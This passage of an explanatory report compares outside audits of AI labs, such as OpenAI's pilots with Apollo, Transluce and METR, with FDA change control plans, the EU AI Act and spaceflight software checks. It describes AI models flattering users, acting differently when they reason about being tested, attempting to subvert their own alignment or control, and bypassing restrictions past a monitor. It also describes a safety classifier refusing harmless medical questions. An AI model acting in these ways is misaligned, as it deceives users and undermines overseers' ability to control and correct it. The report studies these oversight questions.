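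OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. thezvi reports that the stated reason for the firings involved sharing information with an outside safety project. It argues that the firings, justified or not, could discourage other staff from speaking to assessors. It also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

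OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and they have a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord.

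The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce says in its own announcement that its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". OpenAI is probably right that the access is unusually deep, since earlier outside testers rarely saw training records or source code. The agreements could satisfy the Accord, whose terms are much weaker than what Altman promised.

The lack of access to Slack could matter a good deal. In April 2025, an assessor who saw only OpenAI's formal evaluations of the GPT-4o update would have missed the reported Slack discussion of its flattery. But if employees knew outsiders were reading every channel, some might hold their most candid conversations elsewhere. Letting assessors search only messages about a particular model or incident would be a reasonable compromise.

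### Who decides what counts as a pass

An assessor with full access can still miss a fault if the company has chosen what to measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that when the company identifies a type of failure, it often writes a fixed set of tests for it. The tests for GPT-6.2 covered failures such as agents bypassing restrictions, misleading users, taking destructive actions or carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. Such tests can show whether a known problem has come back. To find other problems, OpenAI also studies models in real use and has AI agents search for misbehaviour.

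OpenAI compared some of its test results with behaviour in real use. Models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. But models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. The tests were therefore useful for ranking models, but their failure rates could be misleading. That is a problem for any fixed pass mark, because a company that accepts failures in 2% of cases needs to know the real rate, not only that the new version fails less often than the old one.

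Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of evaluations like these, and it can run its own. This is useful because if Transluce finds that OpenAI has no good test for some kind of manipulation, OpenAI can write one before the behaviour reaches users. But OpenAI chose the evaluations that Transluce will review, and somebody still has to decide how much coverage is enough.

Apollo had more influence over its criteria. Six weeks before the agreement, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that any developer should be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the systems that align or control it or its successors:

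- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not find a tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The company would detect reasoning that led to it.

OpenAI accepted these four claims as the basis of the pilot, so the standard comes from an outsider. OpenAI still controls much of the evidence, however. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says the company can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

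A single clear attempt would disprove the third claim, but confirming it is very hard. Suppose Apollo examines a random sample of 3,000 internal sessions and finds no attempts. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time, so Apollo could be reasonably confident only that the rate is not much higher than 1 in 1,000. If OpenAI's staff had run a million sessions, as many as 1,000 could still contain an attempt. The calculation also assumes that Apollo would recognise every attempt it read, which depends on the fourth claim.

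Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define the measures and criteria, instead of only validating a company's chosen approach. They would protect the criteria from gaming and give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions. The auditor would also check whether a company follows its published safety policies, a check that thezvi found missing from OpenAI's pilots.

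The paper lists staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce among its authors, and their organisations would presumably gain if auditors had a larger role. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and OpenAI's failure to test GPT-4o for flattery supports it.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion and deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this visible:

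- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly reports on the properties of a particular system. The paper recommends this as a baseline for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than about a year behind the best.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and reduces the need to take the company's word. It also covers risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
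- **AAL-3** would have the auditor take still fewer assumptions for granted while examining the company's systems, procedures and risks. The paper doesn't consider it feasible yet.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

Suppose a company says that a monitor reads every session of its internal agents. At the first level, an auditor might study the company's description of the monitor and test the version the company supplies. At the second, the auditor could also examine the code, interview the people who run the monitor and compare a sample of sessions with the monitor's records. At the fourth, the auditor would need to be able to detect agents that the company had deliberately left out of those records, perhaps by accounting for all the company's computing power.

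OpenAI's pilots don't fit exactly into these levels. Apollo has more access to training records and code than most outside testers have had, but the agreement covers only certain claims, models and periods. METR's assessment in February and March looked at risks across each company, as the second level requires, but relied heavily on information from the companies. All of them probably fall between the first two levels. None could rule out deception, so a finding of "no evidence of subversion" doesn't prove there was none.

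### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them fails. They describe the aim as "living assessments, not stale PDFs". For example, an evaluator might report that a company's monitor stopped 96 of 100 planted attempts by agents to bypass a restriction, and attach four conditions to that finding.

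| Condition | How to check that it still holds |
|---|---|
| The agents run on the same model snapshot | Compare a hash of the weights |
| The monitor uses the same model and instructions | Compare hashes of both |
| The agents have the same tools | Read the company's record of changes |
| The monitor reads every session | Compare the number of sessions started with the number read |

If the company gives its agents a new tool in the fourth week, the finding lapses because the 96 no longer supports a claim about the system in use. The monitor hasn't necessarily become worse. The evaluator can repeat the test with the tool switched on and issue a new finding.

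A finding with too few conditions will still count as valid after changes that should have ended it, but one with too many soon becomes useless. If a finding has ten conditions, and each has a 5% chance of failing in any week independently of the others, the chance that all ten hold for a week is about 60%. The chance that they all hold for six weeks is less than 5%. Evaluators should therefore list only the conditions that the result depends on.

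The paper recommends checking different parts of a company on different schedules. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in periodic deep assessments. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, including the API's behaviour and the configuration behind it. METR's February assessment is an example of a periodic assessment, and hourly tracking of API outputs could provide part of the continuous monitoring.

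A finding can lapse automatically only if somebody notices that a condition has failed. Outsiders can detect some changes through the API, but they can't see a new instruction to an internal monitor, and the company may not realise that the change affects an old finding. An embedded evaluator with access to the record of changes could notice this, at least while the assignment lasts. The need can arise quickly. In the July pilot review, METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked.

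Transluce's six-week visit to OpenAI should end around mid-January 2027. Transluce intends to return early that year for a broader assessment of about eight weeks, though the details aren't final. If OpenAI changes its alignment evaluations between the two visits, the first report could become outdated without anyone at Transluce being able to tell.

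## Rules for systems that change after approval: medical devices and the EU AI Act

Evaluators who work under voluntary agreements can't stop a company from changing its system after their report comes out. Regulators who approve products have more power, but they need a way to allow useful changes without reviewing every one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices before companies can sell them, has developed one of the most detailed methods of doing this for AI.

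A medical device maker normally has to file a new FDA submission when a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For an AI model that improves with new data, this could mean a review after every retraining. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker states what it will change, how it will test each change and what could go wrong. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without another submission.

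The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what such a plan should contain. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025. The recommendations aren't binding, but a statute gives the agency the power to approve these plans.

### The three parts of a plan

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software for intensive care units reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms.

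The plan's description of modifications lists each intended change and the performance the maker expects from it. In this example, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, while sensitivity, the share of unstable patients the software detects, must stay within a set margin of the original. The description also covers how often updates will happen, whether they will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the maker can test, so "improve the model" would be too vague.

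The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test it against set pass marks, and release the update for each change. Developers must not have access to the test data while building the new version. If the new version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the result and doesn't release the change. The protocol also covers what the maker will tell users and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

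The guidance recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose the software originally detects 90% of unstable patients and each update may lose up to two percentage points. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates could reduce the detection rate to 80% without failing a test. Comparing each version with the original as well would keep the rate at 88% or above, apart from statistical error.

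The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the tests address those risks, how the changes might affect each other, and what their combined effect might be. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why the combined effect matters. The company had judged each change beneficial on its own, but together they made the model flatter users.

### Changes that fall outside the plan

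A plan covers only the changes it lists, and only if the maker follows the protocol. The FDA's invented examples show where the limits lie:

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones with suitable cameras | A thermal camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
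| Feeding tube checker for chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Also detecting collapsed lungs |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |

In the intensive care example, retraining happens to make the model able to predict instability. This could be an improvement, but the plan contains no tests for predictions, so the maker can't advertise the new ability without another submission. In the ventilator example, the change is on the list but still falls outside the plan, because the maker couldn't obtain the correct answers in the way the protocol required.

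Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission. Otherwise a maker could lower a pass mark after seeing the test results. A device that departs from its plan would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seek to seize it or get a court order against its sale. This makes the plan much more enforceable than a company's promise to test its updates.

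The guidance allows for automatic updates, but recommends that makers set limits on them and discuss them with the agency first. It also recommends telling users that the device has a plan for changes and that updates may affect its performance. A hospital should then be able to find out which version it has and what changed, whereas customers who access a chatbot through a model alias often can't.

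### Fibresolve: a real device that changed

Fibresolve, software from the company Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs that is hard to distinguish from more than 200 others. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the result is supplementary information for a referral, so doctors don't rely on it alone for a diagnosis.

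*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under the device's plan. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a full breath). If this information is missing, the system uses version 1 alone.

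The protocol required a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new version isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The margin was ten percentage points each for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly classifies). Both versions analysed the same 300 patients.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
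|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 83 patients with the disease | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, 217 patients without it | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because both intervals lie well above −10. They also include zero, so the results don't establish that version 2 is better than version 1. The percentages imply that the versions disagreed on ten patients, with version 2 correct on eight of them and version 1 on two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

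Ten points is a wide margin for software that finds 41% of cases, because a loss that large would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it now identifies. The protocol also required sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. The margin alone would have allowed sensitivity to fall to 31.0% and specificity to 76.6%, so only the specificity minimum was stricter than the margin.

Testing both versions on the same patients is efficient because differences between patients can't distort the comparison. But Imvaria had already validated version 1 on these patients, and their records came from collections assembled between 2005 and 2018, so the test gives little evidence about newer scanners or a changing patient population. If Imvaria also used these patients to test versions 3 and 4, its developers might gradually learn what performs well on them. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers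 how they will prevent this.

The study has other weaknesses as evidence about the plan. Imvaria's staff helped write the study, and it describes only the plan's permitted changes and protocol, not an impact assessment. It also says the plan was part of the device's original authorisation in 2024. However, a record from FDA (2025) lists a submission called "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", cleared on November 7, 2025, and the agency's clearance letter confirms that it reviewed a plan then. Both accounts could be right if Imvaria revised an earlier plan. The date matters because a margin chosen before the results are known is much better evidence than one chosen afterwards, and outsiders need to be able to tell which this was.

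The FDA received the 2025 submission on June 30 and took more than four months to clear it. A maker with a suitable plan avoids a similar wait for each later change listed in the plan, though it must still test each one.

### Few plans and little follow-up

Most makers of AI devices haven't used this option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). More than half of those plans were for radiology devices. The FDA published its final guidance only that December, so this figure may understate later interest. But Dabek and colleagues, who studied devices from 2023 to 2025, also found that most makers weren't using plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*. They called this a "missed opportunity"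 to improve the devices.

A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the other makers are changing their devices improperly. Some may rarely update them or may make only small changes that need no submission. Others may not know early enough which changes they will want. A plan has to be specific, which is harder when the technology is changing quickly.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that the documents for only 62 of 692 AI devices (9.0%) included a prospective study for monitoring after approval. The review counted only what was in the documents, so some makers may have monitored their devices in other ways. Still, hospitals and researchers would have had little public evidence of how most of these devices performed in use. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts the number of authorised AI devices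 at more than 1,247 by mid-2025.

It may also be hard to tell whether an update has harmed a particular group. In the 2024 sample, only 26 of the 168 public summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 73 reported their sex. Without these figures for the original device, outsiders have no baseline for judging a later version.

A change control plan can't replace this follow-up, because the plan covers only changes the maker intends to make. Changes can also have effects nobody intended, like the faults in Claude's servers in 2025, and a hospital's patients can change while the software stays the same. Neither would necessarily trigger the tests in the protocol.

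### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies across many industries. It places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, education and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider carries out this assessment itself, whereas in the FDA's process the agency reviews the evidence and the plan.

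After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, according to a written plan. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace how it operated and identify risks or substantial modifications. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which would have been long enough to cover Anthropic's 2025 investigation. But a log of events may not contain the full text of a conversation, and the Act doesn't list every field that a chatbot's logs would need.

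These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For example, if a company sells software that ranks job applicants, using it to decide which employees to dismiss would alter its purpose. Switching to a new model that ranks the same applicants might affect the software's compliance, but the company would have to test the software to find out.

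For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) has a rule similar to the FDA's. Changes to such a system and its performance aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The Act gives much less detail than the FDA about what this description should contain. A provider could describe its changes broadly and then argue that it had foreseen almost any change, although a regulator might not accept the argument.

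### General-purpose models and the six-month check

Models such as GPT-5 come under a separate part of the Act. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties, and a company that follows it writes and updates a safety report for each model.

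OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company applies this. OpenAI updates a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Its examples, which follow the grounds in the code, are further training, riskier uses or integrations, and serious incidents. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. This resembles the proposal for audit findings that lapse, except that OpenAI decides whether the conditions have changed.

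For its most capable models, OpenAI checks every six months whether an update is due. It considers one unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code's rules for comparing models.

Six months is a long time for a chatbot, and the invented assistant changed three times between January and April. The code partly deals with this by requiring companies to respond to important changes without waiting for the regular check. If a deliberate change to a model makes an update necessary, the company must finish the risk assessment and the report before releasing the change. It is hard to decide which changes are important enough. OpenAI's framework uses the word "materially" in most of its triggers without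 giving a numerical threshold.

The reports also cover a limited set of harms. OpenAI's framework deals with cyberattacks, biological, chemical and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. It includes risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The GPT-4o update caused the model to flatter people, but OpenAI might reasonably have concluded that this didn't change any of the risks in the report. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and says monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it.

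Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, using the API or the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

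These powers could give an evaluator access that a company would refuse under a voluntary agreement. But they are better suited to investigating a suspected problem than to finding one, because the Commission needs some reason to look, and an unannounced update may not provide it.

### Audit laws in US states

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act relies mainly on disclosure. It requires OpenAI to publish how it manages catastrophic risks, and OpenAI uses the same framework to do this. OpenAI also publishes safety reports on its models. Illinois will go further by requiring annual audits from 2028.

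With an annual audit, a company can't wait for a scandal before letting outsiders examine its system. But a change made the day after one audit might go unexamined for almost a year, and auditors might find only records of a fault that the company introduced and fixed between audits. New York City already requires a recent audit for some hiring software. *The Open-Box Fallacy* points out that this law gives a rejected applicant no real way to appeal and doesn't say when an employer must stop using software that remains biased. A state audit would have the same weakness unless a bad result had consequences.

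### One new classifier under different rules

In March, the company behind the invented assistant added a safety classifier without changing the model. The classifier refused 9 of 100 harmless medical questions, and the company loosened it until the number of refusals met the company's limit of 5. The table shows what the company would have to do if the assistant came under each set of rules. In the first two rows, the assistant is a medical device that advises nurses.

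| Rules | Testing | Records and reports | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, classifier in the plan | All the protocol's tests for this change | Internal record, and updated labelling and notice to users where needed | Whether the company may loosen the classifier and try again |
| FDA, classifier not in the plan | Enough to judge the effect, and to support a submission if one is needed | New submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | How many extra refusals are significant |
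| EU AI Act, high-risk system | New conformity assessment if the modification is substantial | Logs and monitoring data in any case | Whether extra refusals affect compliance |
| EU code, general-purpose model | New risk assessment if the reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold | Updated safety report in that case | Whether a separate filter can count as a change to the model |

The first row has the strictest requirements for the failed test. The company would have to record the nine refusals and keep that version of the classifier out of service. The FDA allows a maker to repeat a test if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, but here the classifier caused the failure. Loosening the classifier might be an ordinary part of development or a departure from the protocol, depending on what the plan says about adjustments.

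A system can also pass by luck if it is tested repeatedly. A classifier that refuses 9% of harmless questions in the long run has about a 10% chance of refusing five or fewer in a new test of 100. Its chance of passing at least once in four attempts is about 36%. A good protocol would limit the number of attempts and reserve a larger set of unseen questions for the final test.

If the plan didn't include the classifier, the company would probably need a new submission. A nurse who gets no answer to a harmless question loses some of the device's benefit, and the delay could affect a patient. But the company might argue that one more refusal per 100 questions than in February isn't significant. The guidance sensibly encourages makers to discuss such cases with the agency, though the answer may then depend on the reviewer.

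Under the AI Act, the new classifier would not be a substantial modification if the company had planned for new classifiers in its original assessment. If it hadn't, it would have to decide whether the extra refusals affected compliance with the requirement for appropriate accuracy. A refusal isn't exactly a wrong answer, and the Act sets no limit on refusals. A company that assesses itself also has a financial reason to decide that compliance was not affected.

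The code would probably not require the company to do anything immediately, because the classifier makes dangerous requests less likely to succeed. The rise in refused medical questions wouldn't require an updated report either, because it isn't a systemic risk. Abraham and Bucknall's proposed component trigger, by contrast, would require the company to disclose the new classifier whatever its effect.

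The code matters more if the company removes the classifier in June to save money. The weights would not change, but the company might have relied on the classifier when it accepted the risk of people using the assistant to make weapons. If so, it would need to reassess that risk and update the report if its reasons for accepting it no longer held. A customer who tested the assistant with ordinary questions might notice only that it had become more helpful.

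## How spaceflight verifies software before and after launch

Engineers can rarely physically repair a spacecraft after launch, and a software fault in the first minute of flight can destroy it. Space agencies therefore do most of their software verification before launch, then monitor and correct the software from the ground. NASA and its European counterparts have written many of these methods into standards.

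### Qualification and acceptance

Qualification shows that a design meets its requirements with some margin, and acceptance shows that a particular built item matches the qualified design. Suppose launch will shake a pump at 10 g. Engineers might shake a test unit at 14 g to qualify the design. They would give the flight pump a gentler shake, to expose a loose screw without wearing the pump out.

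Copies of a program are identical, so accepting software mostly means confirming that the right version, with the right settings, is on the right computer. Safety margins still apply to computing resources. NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions*, a list of the evidence needed before people can fly, requires proof that the processor stays below 80% load even in the worst case. Margins are less useful for the values a program handles, because a number just over a limit can stop a program that handled every smaller one correctly, whereas a beam loaded slightly past its limit may only bend.

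Spaceflight teams qualify the parts of a system before the whole. For the flight controls of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, they started with the equipment, then qualified the main computer's software, the assembled stages, and finally the whole system. According to *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of an official inquiry, each level was supposed to check what the previous level could not.

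### Four ways to verify a requirement

A requirement for a capsule might be that it fires its engines 31 minutes after launch to reach orbit. NASA's engineers verify a requirement like this by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration.

| Method | What engineers do | How it could apply to the engine firing |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Run the item under controlled conditions and measure the result | Run the flight software through a simulated launch and time the command |
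| Analysis | Calculate or model the result | Work out the orbit if one engine is weak |
| Inspection | Examine the item or its documents | Read the code to see which clock it uses |
| Demonstration | Operate the item and see whether it works | Have a controller start the firing by hand |

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization treats demonstration as a kind of test and adds a method, review of design, for checking drawings and design documents.

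Testing isn't always the best way to verify flight software. No test bench can reproduce a rocket's acceleration in all three directions, so engineers must simulate at least some of the sensor signals. The result then depends on how accurate the simulation is. NASA also asks for evidence about the simulators and test rigs, because a poor rig can hide a fault.

### How much evidence each program needs

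Software that steers a rocket needs more checking than software that dims the cabin lights. NASA's *Preparing and Evaluating Commercial Services Contracts* tells buyers to require DO-178, an aviation standard that sorts software into five levels. These range from Level A, where a fault could directly cause a catastrophe, to Level E, where a fault would have a negligible effect on safety. The guidance also requires reused safety-critical software to meet all the safety rules for new software.

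For safety-critical code, NASA also requires a measure of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take a rule that fires an engine if the capsule has separated from its rocket and the clock has reached the set time, or if a controller has sent a manual command. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough:

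| Separated | Time reached | Manual command | Engine should fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in separation, the first and third only in the time, and the last two only in the command. All four tests would pass even if the clock were wrong, because they check the logic and not whether its inputs are correct.

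### Tracing requirements and controlling versions

Engineers keep a table that links each hazard to the requirements that control it, and each requirement to its design, code, tests and known defects. They can trace forwards from a requirement to check whether it has a test, and backwards from a piece of code to check whether any requirement calls for it. They can't use the table to find requirements that nobody wrote down.

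The evidence must also apply to the version that flies. Under configuration control, a team fixes an approved version, called a baseline, and changes it only through a recorded request and a review. A document lists what each version contains. Auditors check the records, and engineers compare the flight file's checksum, a simple kind of hash, with the tested version's. The team keeps a list of unsolved problems, and the people responsible for the mission must sign to accept the remaining risk.

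### Independent verification and validation

On its most important projects, NASA has a separate organisation check the software. This is independent verification and validation, or IV&V. NASA's *SWE-141* requires it for crewed missions, projects that cost more than $1 billion and those with significant radioactive material, and for some smaller ones. It defines three kinds of independence:

- **Technical:** the reviewers had no part in developing the software.
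- **Managerial:** they answer to a different chain of command and choose what to examine, how and when.
- **Financial:** somebody outside the development organisation controls their budget.

The reviewers ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it shouldn't, and how it will respond when something else goes wrong. They begin no later than the review of the system's requirements, when mistakes are still easy to fix. They can't examine everything in equal depth, so they concentrate on the parts where a fault would do the most harm.

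If NASA has no money for independent verification and validation (IV&V) on a project that qualifies for it, the project must pay for the work itself or get a formal waiver. A project that pays its own reviewers has some financial influence over them unless another office controls the money.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 veered off course about 37 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine, then broke up and exploded. A board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the cause to software reused from the Ariane 4.

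Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 both used an inertial reference system to measure how they were turning and accelerating. Ariane 5 carried two, an active unit and a backup, with identical hardware and software. Part of that software aligned the unit before launch and produced nothing meaningful after lift-off, yet it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

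About 30 seconds after lift-off, the alignment code produced an error while converting a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The number was too large because Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. To use invented figures, a value that peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5.

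The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error so that the backup could take over. That rule makes sense for random hardware failures, since two units are unlikely to break at once. But the backup ran the same code on nearly the same measurements, and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

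The programmers identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and added protection for four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep processor load below a target of 80%, and reasoned that these values were either physically limited or far from the limit. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Tracing requirements to tests would not have helped much, because every requirement in that specification could have had a successful test.

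Nobody tested the real unit, or even just its real software, on a simulated Ariane 5 flight, though there were two opportunities to do so. The supplier tested the unit under harsher physical conditions than Ariane 5 would produce, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Later, engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of the whole flight, in which the rocket's commands change its simulated motion and the new motion feeds back into the controls. They had planned to include the real units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead.

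Ariane 5's engineers had four reasons for leaving the real inertial reference units out of the flight simulations. The units were already considered fully qualified, the test signals would not have been precise enough, only a model could imitate certain failures, and the units worked in steps of 1 millisecond while the simulator worked in steps of 6. The Lions inquiry board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it risky to rely on the earlier qualification. The equipment tests had not simulated the Ariane 5 flight, so the units were never tested under its conditions before launch. Investigators later ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

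Six days after the explosion, according to ESA's *Measures taken after 1st Ariane-5 test flight* (1996), the heads of the European and French space agencies strengthened the investigative powers of the rocket's qualification review and ordered specialised audits. The board added 14 recommendations in July, most of them for completion before the next flight. Among other things, it wanted the project to:

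- switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off;
- put trajectory data into specifications and test requirements;
- run complete closed-loop simulations with as much real equipment as possible before every mission;
- keep sensors sending their best available data after an error;
- bring in outside reviewers, and have reviews judge the substance of arguments instead of checking that somebody had carried out the verifications.

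The last recommendation matters because reviews at every level had missed the problem. The board also criticised the project's habit of treating software as correct until somebody proved otherwise. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

### Watching a spacecraft after launch

A spacecraft sends telemetry, a stream of measurements such as temperatures, voltages and computer status, which operators compare with preset limits. The onboard software can respond by itself when some limits are crossed. For example, if a cooling pump draws too much current, the software switches it off and starts a spare.

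*Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise et al., 2021) describes a layered fault response for the first test flight of Starliner, Boeing's capsule for taking astronauts to the International Space Station. The flight had no crew, so the onboard software was the first to respond to faults, followed by controllers in Houston. Astronauts on the station would also have watched the capsule's telemetry when it was nearby and ordered it away if it broke a preset limit.

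If a robotic spacecraft can't resolve a serious fault, it typically enters safe mode. It shuts down equipment it doesn't need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. This gives engineers time to think, but it works only if the spacecraft can wait safely. Starliner could pause a rendezvous by moving to a safe parking orbit. A rocket that is still climbing can't pause, which is why shutting down Ariane's guidance led to the loss of the rocket.

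Engineers record each unexpected event as an anomaly and keep the record open until they have explained it or formally accepted the risk. NASA investigates the most serious near misses as "high visibility close calls". It designated about 24 between 2004 and March 2020, including a 2013 leak that could have suffocated an astronaut in his spacesuit.

Investigators and controllers also need a copy of the flight system on the ground, usually the flight software connected to real or simulated hardware, so that they can reproduce a fault or try a correction. Test results can be misleading if the copy hasn't been updated to match the spacecraft. Dempsey and colleagues warn that a training simulator may run older software than the capsule, and that teams must keep track of the differences. Some simulated components are also much cruder than the real ones.

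### Changing software in flight

Controllers prefer the smallest change that will solve the problem. Dempsey and colleagues, who were NASA flight directors, describe several options:

| Change | How the team checks it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A whole new flight plan | Agreement from everyone affected, then simulations of normal and abnormal conditions on a ground rig | Normally many months |
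| New values in a settings file | Several teams confirm the values, and the software may run for hours in a simulator | Usually within 24 hours for the space station, and as little as 4 for Starliner |
| A command to skip or force one step | Controllers practise with such commands before the flight | Available during the flight |

Even skipping a step can have surprising effects. In one rehearsal of Starliner's return, controllers skipped a step that a simulated failure had made impossible. Later commands depended on that step's trigger. With the trigger gone, the software immediately ran every command up to the next unmet condition. The controllers had to undo some of the re-entry preparations by hand.

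After testing a change, controllers send it to the spacecraft and check that the file arrived intact. They commonly keep the old version in memory so that the computer can restart with it if the new one fails. The start-up program then has to find a working copy, and this search is among the faults and functions that NASA tests independently. Going back to the old software won't recover fuel that the new version has burned, so controllers try to install changes during a quiet part of the flight.

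### Starliner's wrong clock

Starliner lifted off on December 20, 2019, and its Atlas V rocket put it exactly where planned. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) reports that the capsule then had to fire its own engines 31 minutes into the flight to enter a stable orbit, but the firing didn't happen.

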